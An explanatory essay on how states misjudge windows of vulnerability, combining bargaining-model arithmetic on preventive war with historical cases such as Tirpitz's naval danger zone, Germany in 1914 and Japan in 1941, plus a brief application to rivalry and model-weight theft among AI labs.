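# Windows of vulnerability: how states and AI labs misjudge when a rival is most dangerous

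## What is a window of vulnerability, and how can it be misjudged?

A window of vulnerability is a limited period when a rival could harm or coerce a state or company more easily than before or after. For the rival, the same period is a window of opportunity. The phrase "window of vulnerability" became common in the United States around 1980, when analysts feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most American missiles in their silos. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, nobody could cite a Soviet authority for this thesis.

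People act on such beliefs, sometimes by attacking first. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguishes preventive attacks, which a state launches because its rival will probably be stronger later, from pre-emptive attacks, which it launches because the rival seems about to strike. He classes Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt as preventive and its 1967 attack as pre-emptive. A government that fears an imminent attack can look at mobilisation and troop movements, and it will usually know within days or weeks whether it was right. If it fears decline instead, it has only a forecast, often several years long, and once it acts on that forecast it may never find out whether it was accurate.

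Van Evera argues that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality", and he borrows Bismarck's description of preventive war as suicide from fear of death. According to the summary of his book *Causes of War*, real fluctuations in relative power are rare today, but policymakers often wrongly believe in them. Testing this strong claim requires first defining what it means to be wrong about a window.

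### Two curves and three dates

Suppose one curve shows a rival's striking power each year and another shows the strength of one's own defences. Exposure is how much the rival could take or destroy at a given date, with the capabilities both sides have then. The figures below are invented, and exposure in them is simply striking power minus defensive strength.

| Year | Rival's strength | Own defences | Exposure |
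|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 62 | 18 |
| 3 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| 4 | 115 | 90 | 25 |
| 5 | 125 | 115 | 10 |
| 6 | 130 | 140 | 0 |

The rival is strongest in year 6, but by then the defences have overtaken it and it can achieve nothing. The peak date, when exposure to the rival should be highest, is year 3. An analyst who tracks only the rival's strength will put the peak date three years too late, even with perfect intelligence about the rival.

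Misjudging one's own side does just as much damage. If the defence programme stalls for a year after year 3, exposure in years 4, 5 and 6 becomes 50, 35 and 15. The peak comes a year later and is almost 50% higher, and the window is still open at the end of the table, although the rival has not changed.

A state's exposure depends on more than the gap in forces. Van Evera points out that windows are larger when conquest is easy, because a small advantage in forces then wins a lot of territory. When conquest is hard, the same advantage may gain an attacker very little.

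When the rival is most likely to act depends on what it believes about its own future, which neither curve shows. If its leaders know about the defence programme, they can see that their chances fall after year 3 and have a reason to act around then. If they look only at their own growth, they may wait for year 6 and miss the window. They may also have no wish to attack in any year. Rising states can be dangerous as well as declining ones. Van Evera, following Robert Gilpin, notes that rising states often demand the status they think their new strength entitles them to, and they cannot easily bind themselves not to use that strength later (the commitment problem).

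Governments also publish planning dates. A planning date is the date by which an actor chooses to be ready, and planners often deliberately set it earlier than the date they think most likely. If a planning date passes without incident, that alone does not show that anyone made a bad forecast.

### The possible errors

With the curves and dates kept apart, it is possible to say what kinds of mistake there are:

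- An actor can believe in a window that does not exist, or that is far smaller than it thinks. This is a false window, and it can lead to wasted money or a needless war.
- An actor can miss a real window, usually because it overrates its own defences or underrates how fast the rival is growing.
- It can be right that a window exists and wrong about its size, for instance by counting weapons that the rival could not use to much effect.
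- It can get the opening or closing date wrong, in either direction. The closing date is the harder of the two, since it depends on programmes that neither side has finished.
- It can estimate exposure well and still misread the rival's timetable, and so expect an attack in the wrong year or from a rival that has no such plan.

These errors can offset each other, so a forecast may get the year right for the wrong reason. Scoring past estimates by their dates alone is therefore rather unreliable.

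### Tirpitz's danger zone

Alfred von Tirpitz became Germany's naval secretary in 1897 and set out to build a battle fleet against Britain. According to Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, the finished fleet was to have two-thirds of Britain's strength in capital ships, enough for a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. Britain would then have to accept Germany as an equal world power. Until it was finished, however, the fleet would be large enough to alarm the British but too small to stop them from attacking. In his memoirs, *Erinnerungen* (1919), Tirpitz called this period the *Gefahrenzone*, or danger zone. *The Copenhagen Complex* (Steinberg, 1966) traces the German fear of such an attack to Britain's attack on the Danes at Copenhagen in 1807.

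The earliest answer to when the danger zone would end rests on a draft memo by officials of the Imperial Naval Office, *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), in German History in Documents and Images. The officials put the German battle fleet at one-third the size of the British one and expected it to reach two-thirds once the new programme was complete. The programme ran for seventeen years, which gives 1917. The officials compared the two fleets as they would stand in 1920, but they did not call that year the end of any danger. They considered the objection that Britain would go on building, but argued that it had too many old ships to replace to expand its fleet at the German rate, and that it would struggle to find the crews.

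Everything hung on that reply. If G and B are the two fleets at the start, and g and b what each side adds per year, the time Germany needs to reach two-thirds is

(⅔B − G) ÷ (g − ⅔b).

Suppose British naval strength is 100 and Germany's is a third of that, and Germany adds 2 points a year, a rate chosen here to fit the seventeen-year programme. The danger zone ends when Germany reaches two-thirds of British strength. That takes about 17 years if Britain only replaces old ships, 25 if Britain adds 1 point a year, and 50 if it matches the German rate. If Britain adds 3 points a year, Germany never reaches two-thirds. A fairly modest British reply was therefore enough to delay the end of the danger zone by decades, and the German planners had assumed there would be no such reply.

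Britain responded by building larger battleships as well as more of them. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, an extract from the same memoirs, recalled that the Admiralty adopted the dreadnought, a new and larger class of battleship, hoping that Germany could not bring ships that size through the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea. Germany then had to pay for both dreadnoughts and a wider canal, which added to the work it had to finish before its fleet was safe. Germany built three large ships a year from 1906 and four a year from 1908. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, describes reports that reached London early in 1909 that Germany had secretly ordered battleships ahead of its published timetable, and that materials for ships due in April 1909 had already been in the yards the previous November. The British government responded that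 year with a massive building programme and new taxes. Bönker concludes that the race "was decided almost as soon as it started", and that German naval leaders struggled until 1914 to admit it.

In the same year, Tirpitz estimated that the danger would last about five more years, according to *The Tirpitz Danger Zone* (2021) on the history blog Roads to the Great War. That would put its end in 1914, earlier than the dates implied in 1900, but he was now using a different test. He wanted about 60 percent as many dreadnoughts as Britain, superiority in submarines, new harbours on the North Sea, fortifications on the island of Heligoland and, above all, the wider canal, which was due in June 1914.

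Röhl (2014), in *The battlefleet and the growing risk of war with Britain (1911–1912)*, reports that in 1911–12, with perhaps half of the five years gone, Tirpitz still called the moment "as unfavourable as possible" and thought that every additional year would help. Others in the navy wanted to delay a confrontation at least until the autumn of 1914, when the canal would be able to take dreadnoughts. At the Kaiser's war council of 8 December 1912, the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, pressed for an early war. According to Clemmesen's *The Unavoidable Vision Failure*, Tirpitz objected that the canal and the Heligoland base were unfinished, and some days later he stressed the need to complete another battle squadron and find more men for the fleet. The army and navy thus held opposite views about whether waiting would help Germany.

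What receded, then, was mainly the part of the estimate that depended on Britain. The canal opened on schedule and most of the other shore works were ready. Whether the fleet itself had reached safety by August 1914 depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Germany | Britain | German share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in commission (Roads to the Great War) | 22 | 29 | 76% |
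| The same types, in service or under construction (Bönker) | 26 | 45 | 58% |
| Relative strength of the two navies (U.S. Naval Institute) | 1 | 2.5 | 40% |

Germany had passed its two-thirds target by the first count but not by the other two. The count of ships under construction is the best guide to the future, since it shows Britain about to pull further ahead. Still, the U.S. Naval Institute figure for 1909 was 1 to 3.5, so Tirpitz had some reason to say that each year brought an improvement, even though the number of ships Germany needed to reach its target kept rising.

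The danger zone was a real window in terms of capability, since Tirpitz conceded in 1911–12 that his fleet would hardly stand a chance in battle. There is much less evidence that Britain intended to strike. Tirpitz later wrote that Britain could have attacked without risk in 1904–05, and he pointed to a speech of February 1905 in which Arthur Lee, the civil lord of the Admiralty, boasted that the Royal Navy could strike before the other side had read of a declaration of war. But according to Bönker, France, Russia and the need to save money mostly shaped British naval policy until well after 1906. No strike came, and Tirpitz claimed some credit for this because he had resisted calls for a bigger programme in 1905–06 that might have provoked one. That claim is hard to refute. He also wrote in his memoirs that the risk of war fell every year, which does not fit well with what he was telling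 the Kaiser's government in 1911–12. The memoirs defend his fleet after a lost war, so his earlier statements deserve more weight.

Germany was probably right about its exposure and wrong, or at least far too confident, about Britain's timetable. It also prepared for the wrong kind of harm. German planners expected a decisive battle near their own coast, and Clemmesen shows that they could do little once Britain settled for a distant blockade, which severely restricted trade while keeping the British battle fleet out of reach.

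On the British side, Lord Fisher, the retired head of the Royal Navy, expected Germany to be more willing to risk war once the Kiel Canal reopened in the summer of 1914. War began that August. His timing was right, but Bönker finds that the naval race did not cause the decision for war, so it is doubtful how much of Fisher's success came from his reasoning.

### AI labs

Similar questions arise between AI labs, the companies and institutes that develop frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). A leading lab must judge its rivals' lag, which is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and whether that lag is growing or shrinking. It must also judge its exposure to theft, because anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model. How much a thief could gain depends on how far ahead the model is and how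 well the lab guards it, and this exposure may peak in a different month from the strength of the rival's own research. Governments that see AI as a source of military power face the same problem with each other. They have less evidence than the admirals did, because a battleship takes years to build in a visible yard, while a lab can keep a finished model on its own servers without announcing it.

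## Why does an expected loss of advantage push an actor to move early?

An actor that expects its advantage to shrink has a window of opportunity now and faces a window of vulnerability later. This gives it a reason to attack while it is still ahead, as Moltke wanted Germany to do in 1912. But war is expensive, and a rival that would probably lose a war today has a strong reason to offer concessions to avoid one. The expected decline therefore doesn't explain by itself why the two sides fight instead of settling.

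### Why a bargain can fail

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. State A would win a war 60% of the time, the winner takes everything, and fighting destroys a tenth of the territory's value. War is worth 54 to A on average and 36 to B, so any peaceful division that gives A between 54 and 64 leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that such bargains exist under very broad conditions, and argued that essentially two mechanisms can explain why rational leaders miss them. One is private information, where each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to misrepresent them. The other is the commitment problem.

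Better intelligence helps with the first mechanism but may do nothing for the second, because even an accurate estimate of a rival can lead to war. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. The British made a series of concessions because they were unsure of Hitler's aims, but they grew more willing to fight as they became surer of what he wanted.

To see how the commitment problem works, suppose B is growing stronger, so that A's chance of winning a war will fall from 60% this year to 30% next year. A expects B to insist next year on a division of territory that reflects the new odds, because A's threat to fight will be worth much less. To stop A from attacking now, B has to offer it something worth at least as much as a war fought at 60% odds. B can hand over more of the territory at once, but at most all of it. Any further compensation has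 to be a promise about later years, which B will have no reason to keep once it is strong, since no court can enforce it. If B's concessions today, plus whatever A can rely on getting later, are worth less than a war today, A attacks, even though both would have done better if B could have committed to keeping its promise.

A can have reason to move early even if it doesn't expect B ever to attack. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) quotes Fearon as writing that the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger.

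Powell states the general condition as a comparison. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save between them by not fighting. For a single shift that both sides know is coming, the condition is short. If D is the change in the odds and f is the fraction of the prize that war destroys, a sufficiently patient declining side fights when

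D(1 − f) > f.

If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough for the declining side to gain by fighting. If war destroys half the prize, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible, so no declining side could gain by fighting for this reason.

Powell shows that pre-emptive attacks fit the same condition. When striking first improves the odds of winning, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so causes a sudden shift in power against itself. He also uses the commitment problem to explain wars over things that supposedly cannot be divided, such as a holy site. Two states could avoid fighting by drawing lots for the site, with odds that match their chances in a war, but the loser might refuse to honour the result.

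### An example with an uncertain date

So far we have assumed that both sides know when the shift will come, but real governments have to guess. The following hypothetical example applies Powell's mechanism to a shift with an uncertain date.

Two sides divide a prize that yields 1 a year. The declining side would win a war with probability p today and p − D after power shifts against it, which has a chance h of happening by next year. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize permanently, and fighting reduces the declining side's payoff once, by c. The discount factor d measures patience, so a payoff next year is worth d times the same payoff now. Let p = 0.6, D = 0.3, d = 0.9 and c = 0.5.

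A prize that yields 1 a year for ever is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 to the declining side, and fighting after the shift is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 = 2.5. Suppose that the rising side offers the entire prize this year, which is the most it can give, and that every later deal leaves the declining side only as well off as a war at that date would. Waiting is then worth

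1 + 0.9 × (5.5 − 3h) = 5.95 − 2.7h.

This falls below 5.5 when h is above about 17%. With the letters left in, the declining side fights now when

h·d·D/(1 − d) > 1 − p + (1 − d)c.

The left side is the loss the actor expects from waiting a year. The right side is what it gains by waiting, which is a larger share of this year's prize than war would bring on average, and a year's delay in the damage and expense of war.

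An actor who puts the chance of a shift at 10% a year waits, since waiting is worth about 5.7, but one who puts it at 25% strikes, since waiting is then worth only about 5.3. If those chances stay constant, the first actor expects the shift in ten years on average and the second in four. The two may agree completely about both sides' present and future strength and about the losses a war would bring, so an error about timing alone is enough to change the decision.

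Misjudging the size of the shift can also change the decision. In the formula, h and D appear only as a product, and with these numbers the declining side strikes when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 5 percentage points over the coming year. If the shift will be 15 points rather than 30, the threshold for h doubles to 33%. An actor that correctly puts h at 25% but expects a 30-point shift will therefore start a war it would have avoided with the correct figure. Tirpitz expected Germany's naval odds to improve, which makes D negative, so no forecast of the date could justify fighting early.

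The 17% threshold also assumes a very generous offer, in which the rising side gives up this year's entire prize. If it will give up no more than 80%, the threshold falls to about 9%, and the actor with the 10% forecast strikes as well. If the limit is 60%, which matches today's odds, the threshold is about 2%. Patience lowers the threshold too, because a patient actor gives more weight to the years after the shift. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the full prize on offer, the threshold is about 7%.

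The assumption about later deals is harsher than the one in the published models. Powell counts everything above the rising side's own war payoff as something it can credibly promise, so the declining side can keep all the savings from later peace. Bas and Coe reach the same division after the shift. How much this matters depends on the cost of war, which is the same for both sides in this table:

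| Cost of war to each side | Threshold for h if later deals are no better than war | Threshold for h if the declining side keeps the savings from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 19% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 20% | It never fights |

In the middle column the cost of war makes little difference, because the declining side expects to bear it later anyway, either by fighting or by accepting a deal just as bad. In the last column a costlier war makes peace much safer, because the declining side keeps what peace saves. An actor's beliefs about how its rival will behave after the shift can therefore matter as much as when it expects the shift to happen. Historical and laboratory evidence is needed to show how often leaders reason this way.

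### Slow decline

A decline can be large and certain and still give no reason to fight. Suppose the declining side in the example will lose the same 30 points, but at 3 points a year over ten years. Each year's loss is below the 5-point threshold, so the declining side always does better to accept a good offer and wait than to fight, even though it ends up just as weak as if the shift had come overnight. To avoid war, the rising side must leave the declining side about 82% of the prize in the first year, compared with 55% if no decline were coming.

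Economic growth usually shifts power at something like this pace. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, points to Japan and Germany in the 1980s, whose economies were rising fast relative to that of the United States. Neither country turned its wealth into a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the Americans never treated them as security threats. (They were also democracies and American allies, so the slow pace can't take all the credit.)

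Even so, a long rivalry can tempt a government to strike when its odds of winning are not changing. Powell's example is a letter that Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower apparently thought that the United States could deter an attack, but he worried about paying for constant readiness. He wrote that the cost might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that it would then have to consider whether to begin a war at the most favourable moment. The usual models treat only fighting as costly. If deterrence is costly too, a state may prefer to gamble on a war rather than pay for deterrence indefinitely.

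### A rival that may be arming in secret

Kocher was summarising a 2014 argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They observe that shifts in power large and fast enough to cause a war almost always come from a government's decision to arm. Arming takes time: a state that starts a nuclear programme may wait many years for a weapon, and a stronger rival that can see the programme can attack before it is finished. If arming were fully visible, the weaker state would expect an attack and not start the programme, so there would be no preventive war.

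On this account, preventive war requires uncertainty. A state may arm in secret, so a stronger rival that sees no programme cannot be sure that none exists. According to Bas and Coe, both sides can act unpredictably in models of this type. The weaker state sometimes arms, and the stronger one sometimes attacks without knowing whether its rival has armed. Some of those attacks hit a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro treat the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example, since the Bush administration believed in a nuclear programme that did not exist.

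A comment under Kocher's article quotes David Lake, who asked where the uncertainty was in 2002–03, when everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. One can answer that the theory requires only that the evidence leave room for error, even if nobody feels doubt. But if leaders were certain on evidence that did not justify certainty, then overconfidence explains part of what Debs and Monteiro attribute to a rational response to doubt.

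Their argument also affects how we should judge past decisions. Suppose, in the worked example, that a rival with a secret programme will have its weapon within a year and a rival without one never will. Then h is the probability that the programme exists, and the stronger state strikes whenever h exceeds 17%. Suppose also that the state's estimates are perfectly calibrated, so that when it puts the probability at 25%, a programme exists one time in four. Three out of four attacks it makes on that estimate will hit a rival that was not arming. Those attacks will look like blunders afterwards, even though the 25% estimate was correct. A list of preventive wars against harmless rivals is therefore not enough to show that governments exaggerate threats.

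### Watching and waiting

States often know that a rival has a weapons programme but not when it will succeed. Bas and Coe built their 2012 model for this situation. One state has a new weapon, and its rival is trying to get it, with some chance of success in each period. The state with the weapon has a motive for war only if it expects the rival to succeed reasonably soon and the resulting shift in power would be larger than what both sides together would lose by fighting. Even a huge shift leads to peace if it is unlikely to happen for a long time.

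A weapons programme normally becomes more likely to succeed as it advances. The state that already has the weapon can therefore avoid war for a while and attack, if at all, when its rival seems close to getting one, though it risks the rival finishing sooner than expected.

Bas and Coe think this helps to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets got the bomb. In the middle and late 1940s, American intelligence agencies agreed that a Soviet test would most likely come by 1953, and they gave a low probability to one in 1951 or 1952. The United States detected a test in September 1949. Some historians have stressed instead that the Americans were unprepared for such a war, or that they found an unprovoked attack morally unacceptable. On the first point, Bas and Coe reply that the military build-up that began in 1950 took only two years, so the United States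 could have carried it out earlier had it felt any urgency. They admit that their model cannot settle the matter, since a government would leave its forces unprepared whether it thought a war was not worth fighting or thought it had plenty of time.

Bas and Coe also apply the model to the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. Māori tribes on the northern coast got firearms from European traders before the southern tribes did, and attacked them in a conflict that lasted almost thirty years. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes expected the Europeans to trade elsewhere soon and wanted to use their advantage before it disappeared. The case fits the model well, but muskets also made raiding easier, and a tribe might have raided for that reason without any forecast of its neighbours' future strength.

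Debs and Monteiro hold that full visibility keeps the peace because the weaker state gives up before it starts. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, the weaker state keeps trying regardless, so full visibility lets its rival wait until the last step and attack when the weaker state is certain to succeed. Concealment makes the date of success so uncertain that the chance in any one year may never look high enough to justify war. Bas and Coe say they took the attempt as given to keep the model tractable. Which result applies depends largely on whether a credible threat can still persuade the weaker state to stop.

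A state that is making slow progress would like to prove it to its rival. Announcing it doesn't work, because a state close to success would say the same thing, so the rival ignores the announcement either way. Thorough inspections can help, but only a state that has made little progress has a reason to allow them.

In a later version, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), one state decides whether to invest in a weapons programme while the other sees its progress imperfectly. The observer again waits until success seems imminent. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the observer finds out. Even if the observer's estimates are unbiased, this alone can produce surprise weapons tests, crises over suspected progress and preventive wars that look mistaken in hindsight.

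The 2012 article also qualifies Fearon's remark about fearing the peace rather than an attack. In his model, power shifts only towards one side, which has no reason to fight while it is gaining. If either side might get the weapon first, each has to consider that the other could then attack to protect its monopoly, and this fear can lead to war before anyone has the weapon. Bas and Coe's example is the 1967 war, when Israel and Egypt both had nuclear programmes. Some historians argue that Israel struck because it took Egyptian troop movements for the start of an attack on its nuclear facilities at Dimona. On that reading, Israel was pre-empting a preventive war that it expected from Egypt. Bas and Coe note that these claims are controversial.

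### Could the rising side give up its future strength?

In all these models the rising side can offer a larger share of the prize but cannot offer to stay weaker. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, thinks the models are wrong to rule this out. A promise to behave well after the shift may not be credible, but a state can cancel a shipbuilding programme or pull troops back from a border today, which leaves it with less power to abuse later. He adds this option to a standard two-period model that can otherwise end in war. Once the two sides can bargain over military resources as well as territory, they always reach a peaceful agreement, however large or fast the shift would have been.

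States have made bargains like this. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept his rebuilt navy at two-thirds of British strength to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Tirpitz later set the same ratio as the point at which Germany would be safe, but Choiseul used it as a ceiling. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 five naval powers limited their fleets, and the United States, which was on course to overtake Britain, gave up 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux suspects that many more cases are invisible, because a state that expects an alarmed reaction may simply build less. That is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to test, since the best evidence would be programmes that states never started.

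Chadefaux lists several reasons such bargains can fail. Some capabilities can't be divided into small enough units. A state can't give up part of its first nuclear weapon, and giving up the whole weapon may be too large a concession even when a rival finds it too threatening to accept. Military experience and knowledge are also hard to hand over, although Chadefaux thinks they matter mainly in combination with material forces, which a state can reduce.

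Wealth raises a harder problem because it pays for both consumption and weapons. Chadefaux suggests that China might not be willing to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Fearon found in an earlier model that two sides could bargain peacefully over things that are also sources of power, such as territory. Chadefaux shows that this bargaining can fail if the two sides value the future differently. A patient declining state wants large concessions now to protect its later position, but an impatient rising state won't make them, even though its growth would later make up for them.

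Other actors can also make an agreement harder to reach or keep. A state that disarms to satisfy one neighbour becomes weaker against the others too, and it may prefer to fight that neighbour rather than accept a worse position against all of them. Leaders who concede power can also put themselves in danger at home. Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi signed a further naval agreement in 1930, which many in the army and on the right regarded as treason, and an assassin tried to kill him that year. Even a leader who survives cannot guarantee that a successor will honour the agreement.

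Bas and Coe defend the older assumption for a different reason. An arms agreement binds only if each side can detect cheating, and the Americans could barely monitor the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s. The rising side could instead give up territory or other resources. That would weaken it for now, but it would still expect to gain from the new weapon, so its rival would soon ask for more. They argue that when the weapon is powerful enough to cause a war, the concessions needed to prevent it would quickly threaten the existence of the state making them.

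This reply depends on monitoring being poor. Chadefaux's solution looks feasible if inspectors can see what a state has dismantled and rebuilding takes years. It is much weaker if the state can rebuild quickly or in secret, because its rival then faces the same uncertainty as before.

Timing complicates even deals that both sides could verify. In a 2018 article, Bas and Coe argue that agreements to stop a nuclear programme are possible only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow. They say these agreements are most likely when the programme is either rudimentary or apparently close to success. A late deal must be more generous, although the threat behind it is immediate conflict rather than sanctions. A government that expects the late deal will therefore refuse the early one and continue its programme.

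## Have states gone to war because they thought time was against them?

Many leaders who started wars said waiting would make them weaker. Van Evera collects such statements from ancient Greece to the 1991 Gulf War, and counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably came from windows or from false beliefs in them. In 1870, Prussia's army chief wanted to fight before French military reforms took effect, while France's war minister wanted to fight before Prussia improved its rifles and copied a French rapid-fire gun. In 1754–56, Britain and France each thought power was shifting to the other.

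Relative power cannot shift against both sides at once, so in each of these pairs at least one side was probably wrong, though the two may have been thinking of different dates or weapons. This is good evidence that imagined windows are common, but not that they cause more wars than real ones do. Van Evera's total of nine wars includes both kinds.

He argues that a window can cause a war that nobody has chosen. A declining state may take bigger diplomatic risks because war now looks less bad than the same war a few years later. It may hurry negotiations and make mistakes, or refuse to negotiate because it expects the rising state to break any agreement. It may also use a crisis to test whether its rival will fight, reasoning that a rival that fights now would have fought later anyway, so the test does no harm. That reasoning is weak, since a rival may fight only because it was provoked.

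Van Evera tests his theory on Japan in 1940–41, Germany in 1933–45 and the United States in 1950–54, looking for behaviour that other theories would not predict. Stam (2001), reviewing the book, thought Van Evera was better at framing hypotheses than at testing them on a small set of cases. The choice of cases matters because two of the three states started wars, and some officials in the third argued for policies they knew might lead to one.

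A state can hold an advantage, know that it will lose it and still not attack. Lebow's *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) suggests that leaders are held back by the absolute cost of a war in lives and money, and by their reluctance to take responsibility for starting it. It also suggests that the more expensive a war looks, the more its absolute cost matters compared with its relative cost. A leader considering a nuclear war might therefore hardly care whether the odds are better this year than next.

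Germany passed up what looked like an excellent chance for war in 1905. It was quarrelling with France over Morocco, and France's ally Russia could do little to help because it had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Germany went to war nine years later, when Russia had recovered. This supports Lebow's doubts about whether states use their advantages. But Van Evera could reply that an advantage gives a state a reason to hurry only if it expects to lose that advantage soon, and German leaders were much more worried about Russia's future strength in 1914 than in 1905.

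### When the preventive motive matters

Levy, in *Preventive War*, takes a position between these two. He finds the preventive motive in many decisions for war but can think of no case in which it was sufficient, so he prefers to treat prevention as a motive or a strategy and is wary of calling whole wars preventive.

He thinks the motive is strongest when leaders expect a large and permanent decline, especially one caused by the rival crossing a threshold, such as building its first nuclear weapon. A fast rise strengthens the motive because it leaves less time to find allies or rearm, and because leaders who don't know how far a rival will rise may take its speed as a sign that it will go far. The motive also depends on what the rival is likely to do with its strength and on the chance of winning now. A limited strike on a weapons programme may not be worth the risk if the rival can rebuild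 within a few years.

Levy also considers the number of great powers. If there are only two, the declining one will have trouble finding an ally strong enough to help, and it can fight with less fear of exposing itself to a third power. If there are several, the declining state has more possible allies and more possible enemies, and both give it reasons to wait.

Domestic politics usually favours delay, because a leader who starts a war faces its political consequences, while one who accepts decline can leave the effects to a successor. This fits Lebow's point about responsibility. But Levy notes some psychological evidence that people tend to take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and that they seem to discount future losses less than future gains. A leader who sees only bad options may therefore gamble on war.

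Levy's account includes so many conditions that one can use it to explain almost any outcome afterwards. It is more useful for comparing decisions. If it is right, we should find that leaders who waited expected a smaller, slower or more temporary shift in power than leaders who fought, or had better alternatives to war.

### Germany in 1914

In the summer of 1914, Russia adopted an army programme that would add nearly half a million men to its peacetime strength by 1917, an increase of about 40%. French loans were also paying for railways in western Russia. Russia expected these railways to let it assemble most of its army in about 18 days instead of 30.

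Germany's war plan depended on Russia's army being slow to get ready. Almost the whole German army would attack France first, and it had about six weeks to win there before Russia could attack in strength. If Russia was ready 12 days sooner, Germany would lose more than a quarter of that time. According to Levy, German military leaders thought they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose to Russia and France together.

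Moltke, the army's chief of staff, made the case for preventive war most directly. The foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled Moltke telling him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Van Evera quotes Moltke as saying during the July crisis that Germany would "never hit it again so well", because France and Russia had not finished expanding their armies.

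Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, was more hesitant. Van Evera argues that Bethmann thought the window too small to justify choosing a general war, but large enough to justify risking one to crush Serbia. In early 1918 Bethmann said the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", and mentioned the military's claim that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later. Jagow and Bethmann both spoke after the fact, when they had good reason to blame the generals. Moltke's remark from July is better evidence because he made it before anyone knew how the war would go.

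The Germans may have overestimated Russia. Its military programme was real and its economy was growing quickly, but in 1913 it produced just under 5 million tonnes of steel, while Germany produced more than 17 million. Extra conscripts and new railways would not by themselves give Russia the heavy guns, shells and trained officers it lacked.

The first Russian army crossed into East Prussia on 17 August 1914, less than three weeks after Russia mobilised and sooner than the Germans had planned for. By the end of the month, Germany had destroyed one of the two invading armies at Tannenberg. Russia did much better against Austria-Hungary, which it drove out of eastern Galicia. The Germans thus underestimated how fast the existing Russian army could move, and probably overestimated how well the future one would fight. Nobody can check their estimate of the future army, because although the Russian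 army was falling apart by 1917, that was mostly the result of three years of war.

Germany had also helped create the problem it feared. In 1913 it enlarged its own army by more than 100,000 men. France responded by extending military service from two years to three, and the Russian programme followed. Russia's railways threatened Germany so much because the German war plan required a quick victory in France. If Germany had planned to defend itself in the west, a faster Russian mobilisation would have been less dangerous.

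Moltke had made much the same argument in December 1912, but Germany did not go to war then. By July 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand had been assassinated and Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was determined to attack Serbia. This supports Levy's view that the preventive motive needs other causes to produce a war.

Levy also asks why Russia confronted Germany in 1914 when it could have waited until 1917. Van Evera's evidence suggests that German fears of Russia's future strength made Russia more afraid of Germany and less willing to wait. General Nicholas Janushkevich, chief of the Russian general staff, later explained that Russia's leaders knew that Germany wanted a war before the programme was complete. They thought that war was inevitable and that a late mobilisation might be disastrous.

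### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders had better numbers for their decline. After Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil, about 80% of which had come from American companies. At the end of July, Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that Japan's oil stocks would last about two years, or a year and a half if it went to war. In October he complained that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour.

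The naval balance was also moving against Japan. In July 1940, Congress had authorised an increase of about 70% in the American fleet. Japanese naval doctrine held that Japan needed at least 70% of American strength to have a good chance of winning a defensive war. The navy's own forecast was roughly as follows:

| Year | Japanese fleet as a share of the American fleet |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% |
| 1942 | 65% |
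| 1943 | 50% |
| 1944 | 30% |

Japan might have waited through much of 1942 if ships had been its only concern, but waiting a year would have used up about half of the navy's fuel before the war began. According to Van Evera, Nagano said on 3 September 1941 that Japan had a chance of winning at present, but "we are getting weaker" while the enemy was getting stronger.

The monsoon would also make landings in Malaya and the Philippines harder after December, and storms would make the northern Pacific difficult to cross. Winter would discourage a Soviet attack in Manchuria while Japan was fighting in the south. Meanwhile, American bombers were arriving in the Philippines. On 5 November, Japan's leaders agreed to go to war in early December unless talks with the United States had succeeded by then.

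This window was real. American shipyards delivered the fleet that the Japanese expected, and Japan could not replace most of its oil without imports. The case is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that windows are nearly always imaginary.

Japan's leaders made their worst error in hoping that early victories would persuade the Americans to accept a negotiated peace. Van Evera calls Pearl Harbor a tactical success but a political disaster, because it roused the American public to fight. A state can be right that its odds will be worse in two years and still have no good reason to attack, if its odds are already very poor.

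Levy observes that weaker states seldom start preventive wars against stronger rivals that are pulling further ahead, but treats Japan as an important exception. He thinks the willingness to gamble when facing losses helps explain this exception. Dale Copeland, a political scientist Levy cites, puts more weight on trade, arguing that restrictive trade policies after the Depression had convinced Japan's leaders that they would lose access to the resources they needed.

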